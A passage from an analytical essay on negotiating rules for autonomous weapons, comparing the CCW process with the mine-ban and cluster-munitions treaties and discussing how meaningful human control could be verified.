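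There is a serious argument for including those armed forces in any agreement. Japan told the UN in 2024 that it wanted effective rules rather than legally binding provisions, made by consensus with all the states that have advanced technology. 日本時事新聞 defends this position by pointing to Japan's neighbours. North Korea and Russia opposed the October resolution and China abstained, and a treaty without them would restrict Japan's weapons but not theirs. The argument is strongest when a treaty would forbid weapons Japan might need for defence, and weaker for a rule its forces would want to follow anyway, such as not launching a munition whose effects no one can anticipate.

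### Treaties made without the main military powers

Campaigners usually respond by citing two treaties negotiated outside the CCW. The CCW's 1996 protocol on mines disappointed governments that wanted a ban. That October, Canada invited them to return to Ottawa within about a year to sign one, and 122 states did so in December 1997. Norway began a similar process on cluster munitions, which scatter many small bomblets, after CCW member states failed to agree to negotiate a ban. In May 2008, 107 states adopted the resulting treaty in Dublin. The United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan and Israel have joined neither treaty.

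Both treaties changed what their parties do. States that joined the mine ban have destroyed more than 50 million stockpiled mines. The treaties also seem to have influenced some states that did not join. The United States has hardly used anti-personnel mines since the Gulf War of 1991, and the last American maker of cluster munitions announced in 2016 that it would stop producing them.

The influence was limited when governments came to think they needed the weapons. Russia has laid mines across much of the front in Ukraine. The United States sent Ukraine cluster munitions from 2023 and anti-personnel mines from 2024. Lithuania left the cluster munitions treaty in March 2025, and all three Baltic states, Finland and Poland then withdrew from the mine ban, citing the threat from Russia. These states were making the Japanese argument after they had already accepted the restriction. Most parties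 have stayed, however, including many that have no dangerous neighbour with a large stock of mines.

A later CCW negotiation on cluster munitions also bears on the 2026 mandate. In 2011 the United States, Russia and China supported a protocol that would have banned cluster munitions made before 1980 and regulated newer ones. Its supporters argued that it would bind the states that held most of the world's stocks. Some fifty governments, many of them parties to the stricter treaty, objected that it would make the remaining weapons look legitimate, and the Review Conference could not adopt it. States can therefore also use the consensus rule to protect a strong standard from a weak one, at least once the strong standard exists elsewhere.

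No such treaty exists yet for autonomous weapons. If the experts propose a protocol in 2028 that restates IHL and leaves each state to decide how much control is enough, its critics will have to choose between that protocol and no agreement, unless they pursue a separate treaty. There may be enough votes for one. If all 98 states that the campaign counted were parties to the CCW, they would make up about 77 percent of its 128 members, well above the two-thirds that many treaty conferences require. But a state that is open to negotiations in Geneva with the United States might not be willing to start them without it, and the First Committee's 163 votes were for talks in the CCW.

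Løvold argues that states serious about protecting people from these weapons will now have to act elsewhere. The ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, took the subject to the UN Security Council three days after the conference. According to the title of her statement (Spoljaric 2026, *ICRC president*), no weapon or method of war should put hostilities "beyond the limits of human control". The Council is unlikely to make the rules, because Russia and the United States each have a formal veto there.

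The choice of wording would also matter more in a separate treaty on autonomous weapons than it did for mines. An inspector can recognise an anti-personnel mine, and a government can count and destroy its stock. But whether a loitering munition is under meaningful human control depends on the particular launch. A treaty that stigmatised weapons "without meaningful human control" would condemn a way of using a weapon, and an army accused of it could usually answer that its commander had been in control. The ban that the ICRC wants on autonomous weapons that target people would work more like the mine treaty. Verification would still be harder than for mines, because armed forces could build such weapons into ordinary drones with a software update, but a strike on a person is visible, unlike a lack of control.
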